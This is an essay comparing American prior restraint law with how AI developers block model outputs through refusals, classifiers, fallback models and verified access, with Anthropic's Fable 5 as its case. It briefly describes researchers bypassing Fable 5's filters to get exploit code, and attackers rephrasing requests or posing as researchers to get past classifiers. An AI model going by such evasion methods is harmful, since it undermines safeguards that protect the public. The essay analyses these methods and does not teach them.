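# Blocking AI outputs in advance or correcting harm afterward: what the law of prior restraint teaches

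## Prior restraint and the points at which an AI output can be stopped

A prior restraint is a government act that forbids speech before it takes place. It is usually a licensing requirement, which makes speakers get permission before publishing, or an injunction, a court order not to publish. A government can instead let people speak and deal with any harm later, through damages, fines or prison. American courts are far more suspicious of prior restraints than of these later measures, even when the speech is the same.

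Companies that run AI models face a similar choice. A developer, or a government giving it orders, can stop an answer before the user receives it, or let the answer through and respond if something goes wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does both, so its published accounts of its safeguards are useful for comparing the two methods.

### Licences, injunctions and later punishment

The doctrine of prior restraint grew out of English press licensing. Until that system lapsed in 1695, every press and printer needed a licence, and nobody could lawfully publish without approval from state or church authorities, according to Justia's online legal commentary *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*. English common law came to reject such censorship but still let the authorities punish a printer after publication. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to abridge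 the freedom of speech or of the press, also limits punishment after publication.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court extended the doctrine of prior restraint to cover court orders as well as censors' decisions. A Minnesota law let courts permanently bar a newspaper from printing "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" matter once it had printed some. The newspaper in the case had run articles tying local officials to gangsters. The justices struck the law down by five votes to four, because an editor who wanted to avoid punishment for contempt of court would in practice have to clear future issues with the judge.

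The U.S. Supreme Court defined "prior restraint" in a later case, *Alexander v. United States* (1993). It adopted a treatise writer's wording, using the term for "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications" issued before the communications occur. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen shops and theatres that dealt in sexually explicit material. After a four-month trial, a jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offences based on four magazines and three videotapes. He received six years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and the trial court ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million.

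Alexander argued that taking his whole business amounted to a ban on his future speech. The majority disagreed because he could open a new bookshop the next day with other money and without anyone's approval, whereas the publisher in *Near* risked contempt of court if he printed another issue of the same kind. The test therefore depends on an order's legal form, meaning whether it forbids speech in advance or requires permission for it. The severity of the order's effect on the speaker does not decide the question. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, found this test hard to accept in a case where the government could destroy lawful books and films along with the business.

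A restriction labeled a prior restraint comes to court under a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional, while one labeled a punishment gets ordinary First Amendment review. The Supreme Court's stated reason, quoted by Justia, is that a prior restraint suppresses speech "before an adequate determination that it is unprotected".

The US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so a filter that a company builds and runs by its own choice is a prior restraint only by analogy, whatever its effect on the user.

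### Overbreadth, vagueness, chill and the two errors of a filter

The term "overbroad", from American speech law, also recurs in arguments about filters. A law is overbroad when it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may legitimately forbid. A court can then strike down the whole law, even at the request of a defendant whose own speech deserved no protection, because the law may be deterring other people from speaking. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the unconstitutional applications must be realistic and well out of proportion to the lawful ones.

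A law is void for vagueness when it is drafted so unclearly that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or when it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. One example in the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) is a loitering ban that defined the offence as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose".

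A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty, a mistake or surveillance. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that speakers may be unsure whether their words are legal, or may worry that the legal system will make a mistake. The Court therefore required prosecutors to prove that the sender of a threat had at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the message as threatening. It accepted that this would make some dangerous threats harder to prosecute.

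Filters, the automated classifiers that check requests and outputs, make two kinds of error. A wrongful block stops a request or output that is lawful and harmless, and a missed harm lets a harmful one through. Engineers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" slightly differently, to describe whether a filter kept to the scope its designers gave it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts a false positive when a filter fires on content outside that scope. The scope includes "dual-use" biology, meaning work that could serve either a cure or a weapon, so turning away a legitimate virologist who does such work is a wrongful block but not a false positive.

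### Where an AI output can be stopped

Suppose a biology student asks an AI model how changes in a virus's genes affect how easily it spreads. On the same afternoon somebody who hopes to build a weapon sends nearly the same words. A developer can keep the answer from either of them at six points:

- by training the model to refuse
- by filtering the request
- by filtering the output as the model writes it
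- by fallback, which sends the question to a less capable model
- by limiting access to verified users
- by withholding the model from everyone

Training is the earliest point at which an output can be stopped. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists it among the defences of Claude Fable 5, a model the company released to the general public in June 2026. The developer sets the general policy before either user types anything, and when the model refuses, the only evidence is the conversation. The user may never learn that a policy was applied. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, observed that a model trained this way will usually still respond and does not necessarily give a reason when it declines, which makes the moderation much harder to notice than the deletion of a social media post. The student can rephrase the question or explain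 the coursework, but the other user can also rephrase it or give a false explanation. If the policy is wrong, only the developer can fix it, by retraining the model.

A filter on the request works separately from the model. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, on every request to a Fable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. So a lecture handout the student attaches could trigger a block even if the question is innocent.

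At this point the requester's purpose is unknown, and the wording of the request is a poor guide to it. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom to do it. Skilled attackers exploit the resemblance between legitimate and dangerous work by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic responds with a safety margin, deliberately setting the classifier to stop some requests that are very likely benign so that fewer harmful ones get past. At its launch Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Since an update in August 2026 it has answered many more educational ones, but it still blocks virology that Anthropic considers dual-use. The student's question could be answered or blocked, probably depending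 on how close it comes to laboratory work.

Filters on the output have better evidence than filters on the question, because a textbook explanation and a set of laboratory instructions look different even when the questions behind them looked alike. But if a filter stops an answer midway, the user has already received the first part (which Anthropic charges for), and only the rest is blocked in advance.

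A blocked question may still get an answer. When a classifier flags a biology request, Claude's consumer apps by default rerun it on Opus 5, a less capable model with its own filters. The student and the attacker both see a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The student can edit the question and try Fable again, or report the block as a mistake. Anthropic says such reports help it narrow the filters, which helps later users, but the student has only the Opus 5 answer that afternoon. The attacker also learns from the notice that the wording triggered a filter.

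That is one argument for hiding a restriction, and Anthropic at first hid one. Fable 5 had limits on work that helps to develop frontier language models, and users could not see them. After AI researchers criticized this, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Notice matters a good deal to the student, because someone who does not know that a restriction caused a poor answer has no reason to complain about the restriction. The developer then loses a source of information about its own errors.

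Verified access relies on evidence about the user rather than the words. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is the same underneath as the public Fable 5.2 but open only to vetted organisations, with prompts and answers kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. When Anthropic exempted some users from its output filters in 2025, it manually checked each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which concedes there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

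This is the best of the six points for telling the two users apart before an answer exists. An applicant also knows that somebody is making a decision and can supply facts for a reviewer to check. But the checks suit laboratories and companies. A student with a personal account and an essay due would most likely fail them because, like the attacker, the student has no institution to vouch for the request.

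A developer or government can withhold the model based on tests of what it can do, without judging anyone's question. Both users then lose it for every other purpose as well. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until its biology filters were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It instead released the model with very broad filters and accepted that they would wrongly block many requests.

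### What can happen once the output exists

If the answer is not blocked, somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can respond to it. The possible responses differ in who decides and how much that person can find out first.

| Remedy | Who decides | On what evidence | Who learns of it | How to correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on notice | The site that hosts the text | A complaint and the text itself | The complainant and usually the poster | Appeal to the site, which can restore the text |
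| Account ban | The AI company | A record of use over time | The user who loses the account | Appeal to the company |
| Civil damages | A court, when an injured person sues | Proof of injury and of who caused it | Both parties, and normally the public | Appeal to a higher court |
| Fine | A regulator or a court | Proof that a person or company broke a rule | Whoever must pay, and often the public | Challenge in court |
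| Prosecution | A judge or jury, on a prosecutor's charge | Proof of the act and usually of a state of mind | The defendant and the public | Defence at trial, then appeal |
| Correction or withdrawal of the model | The developer, sometimes under government order | Reports and tests of a failure | Users, if the developer announces it | A further correction, or restored access |

Removal on notice does little in the virus case. Appel points out that social media companies tend to moderate posts after they appear, for instance when somebody reports one. A chatbot's answer has one reader, who has already read it, so there is nothing to take down unless that reader posts it somewhere.

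An account ban can be based on a pattern of behaviour that no single request reveals. For example, a student who asks about viral genes once and moves on behaves differently from someone who tries forty rewordings of a question the model has refused. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the event, and TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that it "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). However, a ban cannot undo what an attacker has already learned.

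Damages require an injury. The student's question causes none, and the attacker's causes none until he acts on the answer. By then, a judgment against him may be of little use to the victims if he has no money to pay it. The AI company could instead face a fine if a law required safeguards and the company had neglected them. Neither remedy directly burdens the student, though a company that fears them may tighten its filters.

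Purpose first counts in a criminal trial. *Hansen*, a case about a fraudulent immigration scheme, describes criminal facilitation as helping someone with the intent to further an offence, and *Counterman* depended on what the sender of messages understood about them. Neither case concerned weapons, but both require facts about the defendant's state of mind, which a court can look for in purchases, private messages and testimony. On that evidence, the attacker would probably have a case to answer and the student would not. But gathering it is slow, and a prosecution can't begin until someone has committed a crime or at least attempted one.

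Correcting or withdrawing a model is a remedy for a known problem, but it also blocks future outputs in advance. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

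The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic's tests had shown that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. For more than two weeks, the student could not ask Fable 5 about viruses or anything else because of what other people had got it to write about software. In *Near*, a court likewise responded to published articles with an injunction against future ones.

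## The case against blocking speech in advance

The American presumption against prior restraint began with English press licensing, which involved more than approving texts. The Licensing Act of 1662 banned seditious and heretical books and required people to register works with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, before printing them. According to *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* by Yale law professor Thomas Emerson (1955), the Act also capped the number of master printers at twenty, made them post a bond, and let officials search shops and houses, except those of peers, for suspect books.

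Parliament let the press licensing system lapse in 1695 without deciding that it was wrong in principle. The House of Commons sent the Lords a list of objections, and the historian Macaulay, whom Emerson quotes, found that they all concerned details such as petty exactions, restrictions on trade and searches of people's homes. Printers could now publish without prior approval, but the authorities prosecuted seditious libel and blasphemy more often than before.

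The jurist William Blackstone made a principle of this arrangement in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, one of the most widely read works of the American founding period. Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*, an edited text of the 1931 decision, includes the two most relevant passages. Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that anyone who publishes something illegal must take the consequences. He objected to licensing because it made one man the "arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points in learning, religion, and government".

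### Three restraints that failed

The injunction in *Near* applied to the *Saturday Press* and to any similar paper that its publishers might issue under another name. The state did not have to prove that any article was false. As the U.S. Supreme Court described the law, a publisher could avoid an injunction only by proving that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives and for justifiable ends. Violating the injunction could bring a $1,000 fine or a year in jail.

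Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that accusations against officials can do real damage, but he argued that the officials could sue for libel and that a power to prevent publication would be a worse public evil than the scandal. The newspaper was full of antisemitic abuse, yet according to Teaching American History its stories also exposed crimes that led to the conviction of a local gangster. A judge could easily have found the paper scandalous, and suppressing it would have suppressed that reporting too.

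Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, used Blackstone to argue against the majority. Blackstone had objected to an administrative officer who could refuse a licence at will, whereas here a judge had heard a case and found a nuisance. Emerson thought Butler had a good argument on paper, since the publishers would be punished only if they offended again. But he sided with the majority because in practice one judge could jail them without a jury for breaking a very loose rule.

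*Near* left several exceptions open. Hughes wrote that nobody would question a government's power in wartime to prevent obstruction of military recruiting or to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of troops. He also excepted obscene publications and incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. Emerson, a supporter of the doctrine, considered this list careless. He understood the case for the wartime exception, but objected that Hughes had not explained why a court could enjoin an obscene or seditious paper but not a defamatory one, when sedition was one of the main things the English licensers had looked for.

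Other legal systems set different limits on prior restraint. Heldt (2019) explains in *Upload-Filters* that the German constitution bans state censorship before publication without exception, while the European Court of Human Rights accepts some prior restraints if they are proportionate and the publisher can get a quick court ruling.

In 1971, forty years after *Near*, the US government tried to use the wartime exception to have the courts stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. This time the government could identify the exact documents it wanted to suppress. The Supreme Court still ruled against it in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, holding in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification.

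The vote was six to three and all nine justices wrote separately, so the case produced no single test. Two of the strictest tests, as described by Justia, came from Justices Potter Stewart and William Brennan. Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause harm comparable to endangering a transport ship already at sea. At least five justices accepted that a restraint could be constitutional in some circumstances.

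Benno Schmidt's *Prior Restraint and Censorship* (1986) attributes much of the majority's reluctance to the lack of any statute authorising an injunction against publication. It also notes that four justices loosely endorsed a warning that the newspaper might be prosecuted under the espionage laws. The government could therefore fail to block publication and still, perhaps, punish the people who printed the documents.

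*Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) arose after police found six members of one family murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. The state courts restricted what journalists could report, to keep potential jurors impartial and the trial fair. The final order covered confessions, other admissions and any further facts "strongly implicative" of the accused.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that there would be heavy publicity that might affect the trial. But the lower courts had not found that other measures, such as moving or postponing the trial or questioning jurors more closely, would fail. The Court also doubted that the order would work. In such a small town, rumours would spread anyway and might do more damage than accurate news. The order's phrase "strongly implicative" was too vague, and part of the order banned reports of evidence that witnesses had already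 given in open court.

Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion contains the best-known comparison of the two methods. If the threat of later punishment "chills" speech, he wrote, a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. A newspaper that loses a libel case can generally appeal before the judgment takes effect, which gives a higher court a chance to correct any error first, whereas a gag order restricts speech immediately. The Nebraska restrictions, in changing forms, ran from 22 October 1975 until the court seated a jury on 7 January, and the journalists won their case only after that.

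James Goodale, who was general counsel of the New York Times during the Pentagon Papers dispute, wrote in *Legal Pitfalls in the Right to Know* that a restraint makes a story lose its timeliness even if an appeal court lifts it. When a story is found libellous after publication, readers have at least had the chance to read it.

### What goes wrong when an official decides first

Emerson defends the doctrine mostly on administrative grounds. His reasons come from systems in which an official must approve speech in advance, and the first is that they cover so much speech. A licensing office examines everything, including what is routine and innocent, so it has many more occasions to restrict speech than a prosecutor, who deals only with the few publications that somebody complains about.

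Blocking a book is also easy for a licenser, who needs only what Emerson called "a simple stroke of the pen". To punish a book after publication, officials have to commit money and staff to a case against a publisher who has already reached the public, so they think hard before starting. Schmidt adds that once a work is in print, officials can look at whether it has caused harm, and the speaker may have public support.

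Emerson was hardest on the censors themselves. "The function of the censor is to censor," he wrote, and a censor's career depends on finding things to suppress. People who want a book banned lobby the censor, while those who would have benefited from it are scattered and much quieter. Emerson admitted that nobody had adequately studied the psychology of censors, so this part of his case rests on historical examples and common experience. He also conceded that prosecutors feel some of the same pressures, though they rarely spend their whole careers on one kind of offence.

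An applicant for a licence also goes without the protections of a criminal trial. There is no jury, no presumption of innocence and no heavy burden of proof on the government. The applicant can sometimes ask a court to review the refusal, but judges tend to defer to the official's expertise. (The Supreme Court later demanded quick judicial review of film censorship, in *Freedman v. Maryland*, in 1965.)

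The public has little basis for judging a licenser's decisions. After a prosecution, people can compare the book with the verdict and complain if the verdict seems absurd. A licenser usually works informally and partly out of sight, and the public seldom sees the refused book or the reasons for refusing it.

Emerson took seriously one advantage of licensing, its certainty. A publisher can find out what the law allows without risking prison, and some publishers preferred licensing for that reason. But he thought the public got less speech as a result, because the system gave bolder people no chance to publish and risk punishment. He also accepted that severe punishments, ruthlessly enforced, could suppress more speech than licensing, a possibility the doctrine's critics have emphasized.

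These reasons fit a licensing office better than they fit a judge, who hears both sides and rules on one dispute. In "Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint: The Central Linkage" (Minnesota Law Review, 1981), Vincent Blasi tried to show what licensing and injunctions have in common. He argued that officials are likely to overuse both, and that both lead to decisions in the abstract, before the words have reached an audience. He also argued that both imply that speech is unusually dangerous and that the state can be trusted to manage it. The point about abstract decisions is the most persuasive, at least on the Nebraska facts, where the trial judge had to predict how unpublished news would affect jurors who had not yet been chosen.

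### Disobeying an order and arguing later

Under the collateral bar rule, a person who disobeys an injunction generally cannot defend against a contempt charge by showing that the order was unconstitutional, a defense that is available to someone charged under an ordinary criminal law. Anyone subject to an injunction is instead expected to obey it while asking a court to lift it.

The leading case is *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963 an Alabama judge, without hearing from the other side, ordered civil rights leaders including Martin Luther King Jr. not to march without a permit. They marched anyway, on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and the judge sentenced them to five days in jail and a $50 fine each. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. It acknowledged serious constitutional questions about the city's parade ordinance but held that the marchers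 should have challenged the injunction before breaking it. The majority left room for exceptions, such as for a transparently invalid order.

Two years later the Court reversed a separate conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the same leaders, for breaking the ordinance itself on Good Friday. It did so because the ordinance had given officials too much power to refuse permits. A marcher could therefore be jailed for disobeying an injunction that enforced the ordinance, even though the Constitution protected the same march from punishment under the ordinance itself.

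Emerson observed that under licensing, a prosecutor need only prove that the publisher had no permission, so the court never considers the content. Schmidt argues that disobeying any prior restraint challenges the authority of whoever issued it, and enforcing obedience then takes priority over deciding whether the speech was lawful.

### Overbreadth in statutes and in filters

Unlike prior restraint doctrine, which concerns the method of control, overbreadth doctrine concerns how much speech a rule reaches. *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) established that overbreadth must be substantial before a court strikes down a whole statute. Oklahoma restricted political activity by its civil servants, and several of them had campaigned among colleagues for a superior's re-election. They argued that the law was void because it might also forbid harmless acts such as displaying a bumper sticker. The Supreme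 Court called the power to strike down a whole statute "strong medicine" and upheld the law by five votes to four.

*Hansen*, the immigration fraud case, shows how a court can uphold a law that looks too broad by reading it narrowly. Helaman Hansen had taken money from non-citizens by falsely promising that adult adoption would make them citizens. He argued that the statute, which punished anyone who "encourages or induces" a person to live in the country illegally, could also cover ordinary advice and advocacy. The Court disagreed, 7–2. It read the two verbs in their technical criminal sense, meaning to solicit or facilitate a particular unlawful act, so the statute covered little protected speech.

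A filter that works from surface features has no equivalent of this narrowing step. It blocks words, images or topics that tend to accompany harm, even when they appear in harmless material. The digital rights group EFF points out that the removal of extremist material from social media has also removed documentation of human rights abuses. Footage of an atrocity can look the same whether a militant group posts it to recruit or a witness posts it as evidence.

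When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. A criminal statute with those proportions would probably fail the *Broadrick* comparison. If engineers cut the error rate on harmless requests to 0.01%, the filter would still block about 100 of them, roughly as many as the harmful ones it blocks.

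### Whether better accuracy would be enough

Emma Llansó (2020), in *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem*, argues that an improvement like this leaves part of the objection unanswered. She was writing about upload filtering, in which a platform checks posts before anyone else can see them. A more accurate filter still requires everyone to submit what they say for examination and pass before it is published, so she rejects policymakers' repeated promises that better AI would make filtering acceptable. This is Emerson's complaint about breadth, which applies no matter how often the examiner is wrong.

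I find this convincing about form, though accuracy deserves more credit than the title allows.

The censors Emerson described did their harm by refusing speech they should have allowed, so a filter that never blocked lawful speech would remove most of that damage. Speech would still be examined before release, however, and there would still be the question of who had decided that the filter was right. US courts distrust prior restraints largely because of that question.

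Enrique Armijo (2021), writing in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal*, agrees that automated screening works much like a prior restraint. Users get no notice before a post disappears and no reasons that an ordinary person could understand. He adds that machine learning necessarily makes such screening overinclusive, which would normally be enough for a court to strike down a law. But he argues that a private platform's moderation is itself protected speech, whether people or software carry it out, so the First Amendment bars the government from regulating it and gives users no better claim against it.

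Armijo proposes giving users many of the notice and procedural rights that the government owes to speakers. Under his own reading of the First Amendment, users would presumably get most of these rights only if the companies chose to grant them.

### How far the reasons fit an AI filter

Emerson warned that his reasons would not all hold in every situation, and some apply better than others here. His objection to universal screening applies fully, since Anthropic's classifiers check every request to a Fable model. Delay is mostly not a problem, because a classifier takes moments, whereas a book had to wait until an official had read it. A person whose question passes therefore loses almost nothing, although applicants for verified access still have to wait for someone's decision.

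Suppression has become even easier. A licenser at least had to pick up each book, whereas a developer can change one threshold and stop a whole class of requests. The argument about the censor's career needs adjusting because a classifier has no career, but the people who set its threshold are likely to hear far more about one disaster than about thousands of small wrongful blocks. After the export controls, Anthropic added another classifier to Fable 5 even though it blocked more coding work, which fits Emerson's pattern.

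A developer also has a financial reason to avoid blocking too much, unlike the English licensers, who lost nothing by refusing a good book. Anthropic sells its models' answers and stands to lose customers if its filters turn away too much legitimate work. It loosened the biology filters within three months of Fable 5's launch.

The lack of a jury matters less when an AI system blocks an answer, because the user loses the answer but nobody faces prison. The user can also try a textbook or another company's model, while the Licensing Act covered every press in England. Users would have fewer alternatives if a government required every company to use the same filter.

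The collateral bar rule has no direct counterpart here, because a company's filter is not a court order and rewording a blocked question is not contempt. But companies do penalise persistent evasion. A person who kept trying to get round a wrongful block could lose an account for the attempts, and the harmlessness of the original question might be no defence, just as the marchers' constitutional argument was no defence in *Walker*.

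The hidden loss is in one way greater than it was under licensing. A refused author still had a manuscript to show to friends, or to publish when the law changed, whereas no answer exists when a filter stops a request before the model responds. But a developer that keeps its blocked requests can have biologists read a sample and count the mistakes, which gives it a better record of its errors than a licensing office was likely to have. Outsiders can check that count only if the company publishes it or lets them see the requests.

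## The case that punishment afterward can be just as restrictive

The case against advance blocking assumes that more lawful speech survives when the government waits and punishes later. That assumption was disputed within a decade of the First Amendment's adoption. In 1799 a House committee defended the Sedition Act, which made "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government punishable by up to two years in prison. The committee reasoned that the amendment secured only "a permission to publish, without previous restraint", so Congress could punish critics once their criticism was in print. James Madison, the amendment's author, called that reading a "mockery".

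William Mayton, who taught law at Emory University, tells this story in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process* (1982) to show that a government can silence its critics without censors. Over the next seven years, three other American law professors also argued, for different reasons, that courts pay too much attention to timing.

### Four objections to the timing test

Mayton compared licensing, injunctions and criminal punishment by how much lawful speech each suppresses by mistake. Criminal laws against speech did badly because nobody can define the offenses precisely. Unlike burning a draft card, which anyone can see, incitement and obscenity depend on what happens in the minds of the audience. Cautious people therefore avoid lawful speech that might be prosecuted, and officials can choose whom to intimidate.

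One of Mayton's examples is a North Carolina sheriff who announced that he would arrest anyone showing a film not recommended for general audiences. Cinemas obeyed, and sued him only after showing family films had ruined their business. In Atlanta, distributors agreed to stop handling books, magazines and films that the district attorney considered obscene, and he dropped about forty pending cases in return. Mayton says the distributors agreed because they could not afford to keep defending themselves.

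The threat of punishment silences people at little expense to the government. The Supreme Court has said that a free society "prefers to punish the few who abuse rights of speech". Mayton replied that this preference is unsurprising, since few people are hardy enough to speak in defiance of a criminal law. To get an injunction, by contrast, the government has to take a particular party to court over particular words and prove its case every time. Once some twenty newspapers had the Pentagon Papers, a judge compared stopping them all this way to "riding herd on a swarm of bees". Mayton thought this expense protects speech because it limits how often officials will seek injunctions.

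John Jeffries, in "Rethinking Prior Restraint" (Yale Law Journal, 1983), objected that the doctrine groups together two very different things, licensing and injunctions. He argued that licensing deserves its bad reputation because it is overbroad, but that an injunction against particular words is not. He also thought the label distracted judges from asking whether the government may forbid the speech at all. The Minnesota law in *Near*, for instance, threatened people who criticised officials, and a criminal statute in the same terms would also have been objectionable. *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota* (Meyerson, 2001) describes growing scholarly derision of the doctrine and quotes Jeffries's complaint that it had become "so far removed from its historic function".

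In "The Proper Role of the Prior Restraint Doctrine in First Amendment Theory" (Virginia Law Review, 1984), Martin Redish argued that a restraint is suspect when it takes effect before a full and fair hearing on whether the Constitution protects the speech, rather than whenever it precedes publication. Licensing and hurried temporary orders fail this test, but a permanent injunction issued after a trial passes. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, similarly criticizes preliminary injunctions in libel cases because they lead to punishment for speech that a judge has found only *likely* to be libellous, sometimes after hearing from only one side.

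Scordato (1989), in *Distinction Without a Difference*, went further than the other three. An editor under an injunction can still print the article and go to jail for contempt, just as an editor under a criminal statute can print it and go to jail for the crime. Both the injunction and the statute rely on fear of what will happen afterward, without physically stopping the press. He would therefore reserve the term "prior restraint" for physical restraints, such as seizing the speaker's medium.

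Courts did not take this advice. Helle (1994), in *Prior Restraint by the Backdoor*, collected descriptions of the doctrine as ageing and no longer useful, but observed that it persisted. It may have persisted partly because it is convenient for judges. Emerson had pointed out that a rule about the form of a restraint spares them much of the work of weighing their own views on politics or economics against the legislature's. The critics' approach would require judges to do more of that work in every case.

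### A narrow injunction against a vague criminal law

The critics' best example is *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). A New York law allowed city officials to ask a court for an order against the sale of an obscene book. The bookseller could demand a trial within a day of answering the complaint, and the judge had to decide within two days of the trial's end. Officials used the law against a series of booklets called *Nights of Horror*. The judge banned the booklets he had examined and ordered them destroyed, but refused to ban later issues, because he had not seen them. The injunction in *Near*, by contrast, had barred any future issue that was malicious, scandalous or defamatory.

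The Supreme Court upheld the New York law by five votes to four. In the majority opinion, which Mayton quotes, Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the law with an ordinary obscenity prosecution. A bookseller subject to a criminal law has to "dread" that putting a book on sale will lead to prison without warning, whereas under the New York procedure he risked punishment only if he ignored a court order "specifically directed to him".

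Some people in the theatre business wanted a ruling in advance. In the 1920s New York could padlock a theatre for staging an obscene play, and the owner might lose a whole season, so a hint from the district attorney was enough to close a show. The owners of one play asked a court to rule on whether it was legal. The court refused because it said this would turn civil judges into censors of drama, which left the play exposed to police action.

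*Kingsley* proves less than the critics need, however. The New York procedure supplemented the state's criminal obscenity law, so a bookseller still had to fear prosecution. An injunction removes that fear only if the state agrees not to punish anyone until a civil court has ruled. A federal commission on obscenity recommended almost exactly that in 1970, for material whose legal status was in doubt. Mayton's comparison also somewhat favors injunctions, because it sets a carefully drafted injunction against a badly drafted statute, even though some injunctions are as vague as the one in *Near* and some criminal laws are precise. He accepted criminal penalties for breaking limits on campaign donations, because it is easy to tell whether a donation exceeds a dollar limit.

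Hunter (1982) replied in the same law review, in *Toward a Better Understanding of the Prior Restraint Doctrine*, that Mayton's premises did not lead to a preference for injunctions. Hunter raised the collateral bar rule, under which the Birmingham marchers were jailed for disobeying an order they had no chance to contest before it was issued. Mayton thought the rule tolerable for permanent injunctions, which follow a complete hearing, but conceded the objection for temporary orders. His remaining defence was that the Supreme Court had begun to limit how long temporary orders could last and to require notice to the other side.

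Since then the critics have gained some ground in libel law, where the traditional remedy was money alone. Ardia (2013), in *Freedom of Speech, Defamation, and Injunctions*, questions the old maxim that courts should not issue injunctions against libel, now that the internet has drawn attention to the question of how well existing remedies work. Rendleman (2019), in *The Defamation Injunction Meets the Prior Restraint Doctrine*, would drop the maxim and allow injunctions, provided that the defendant gets notice and a hearing and the order forbids only the defamatory statement.

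### How the risk of a mistake silences lawful speakers

The critics' claim that punishment silences people who have done nothing wrong needs explaining, because a lawful speaker should have nothing to fear from a court. The standard explanation comes from *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which treats the chilling effect as a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty.

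He started from the fact that courts make mistakes. A jury may disbelieve a true story, or a judge may misread the law. Rational speakers must therefore allow for the chance of losing in court, even if they know that their words are lawful. Many cannot be sure of that, because the law is vague or the evidence is hard to produce. They must also consider the size of the penalty and the cost of a defence, which they may have to pay even if they win. When the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of it outweighs the benefit of speaking, so lawful speakers keep quiet.

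Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a freelance reporter will earn $1,000 from an accurate story about a builder's unsafe work. She thinks there is a 4% chance that the builder will sue. If he does, her defence will cost $20,000, and there is a 25% chance that she will wrongly lose and owe $200,000.

Her expected defence cost is 4% of $20,000, or $800. The overall chance of wrongly losing is 1%, which adds $2,000 in expected damages. The total expected cost of $2,800 exceeds her $1,000 gain, so she drops the story, although there is a 96% chance that nobody would have sued. The builder's customers lose a warning that might have been worth far more than $1,000 to them, but she doesn't include their loss in her calculation.

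Now suppose the builder could get only a narrow injunction after a hearing. The reporter would still face $800 in expected legal costs, but a mistaken ruling would cost her only the $1,000 fee, and a 1% chance of that adds $10. The total of $810 is less than her fee, so the story is worth publishing. If the hearing cost her $30,000 instead, the total would be $1,210 and she would drop the story again. Mayton conceded this weakness, giving the example of a small retailer who would rather change the stock than pay for a lawyer.

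Courts can also reduce the chill by changing the rules for later punishment. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over an advertisement with some factual errors. The Supreme Court worried that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", so it required officials suing for libel to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Schauer defended favoring speakers in this way, arguing that wrongly suppressing protected speech is usually worse than wrongly leaving harmful speech unpunished. But even if a more protective rule cut the reporter's chance of wrongly losing a suit to one in twenty, her expected cost would still be $1,200, mostly in legal fees.

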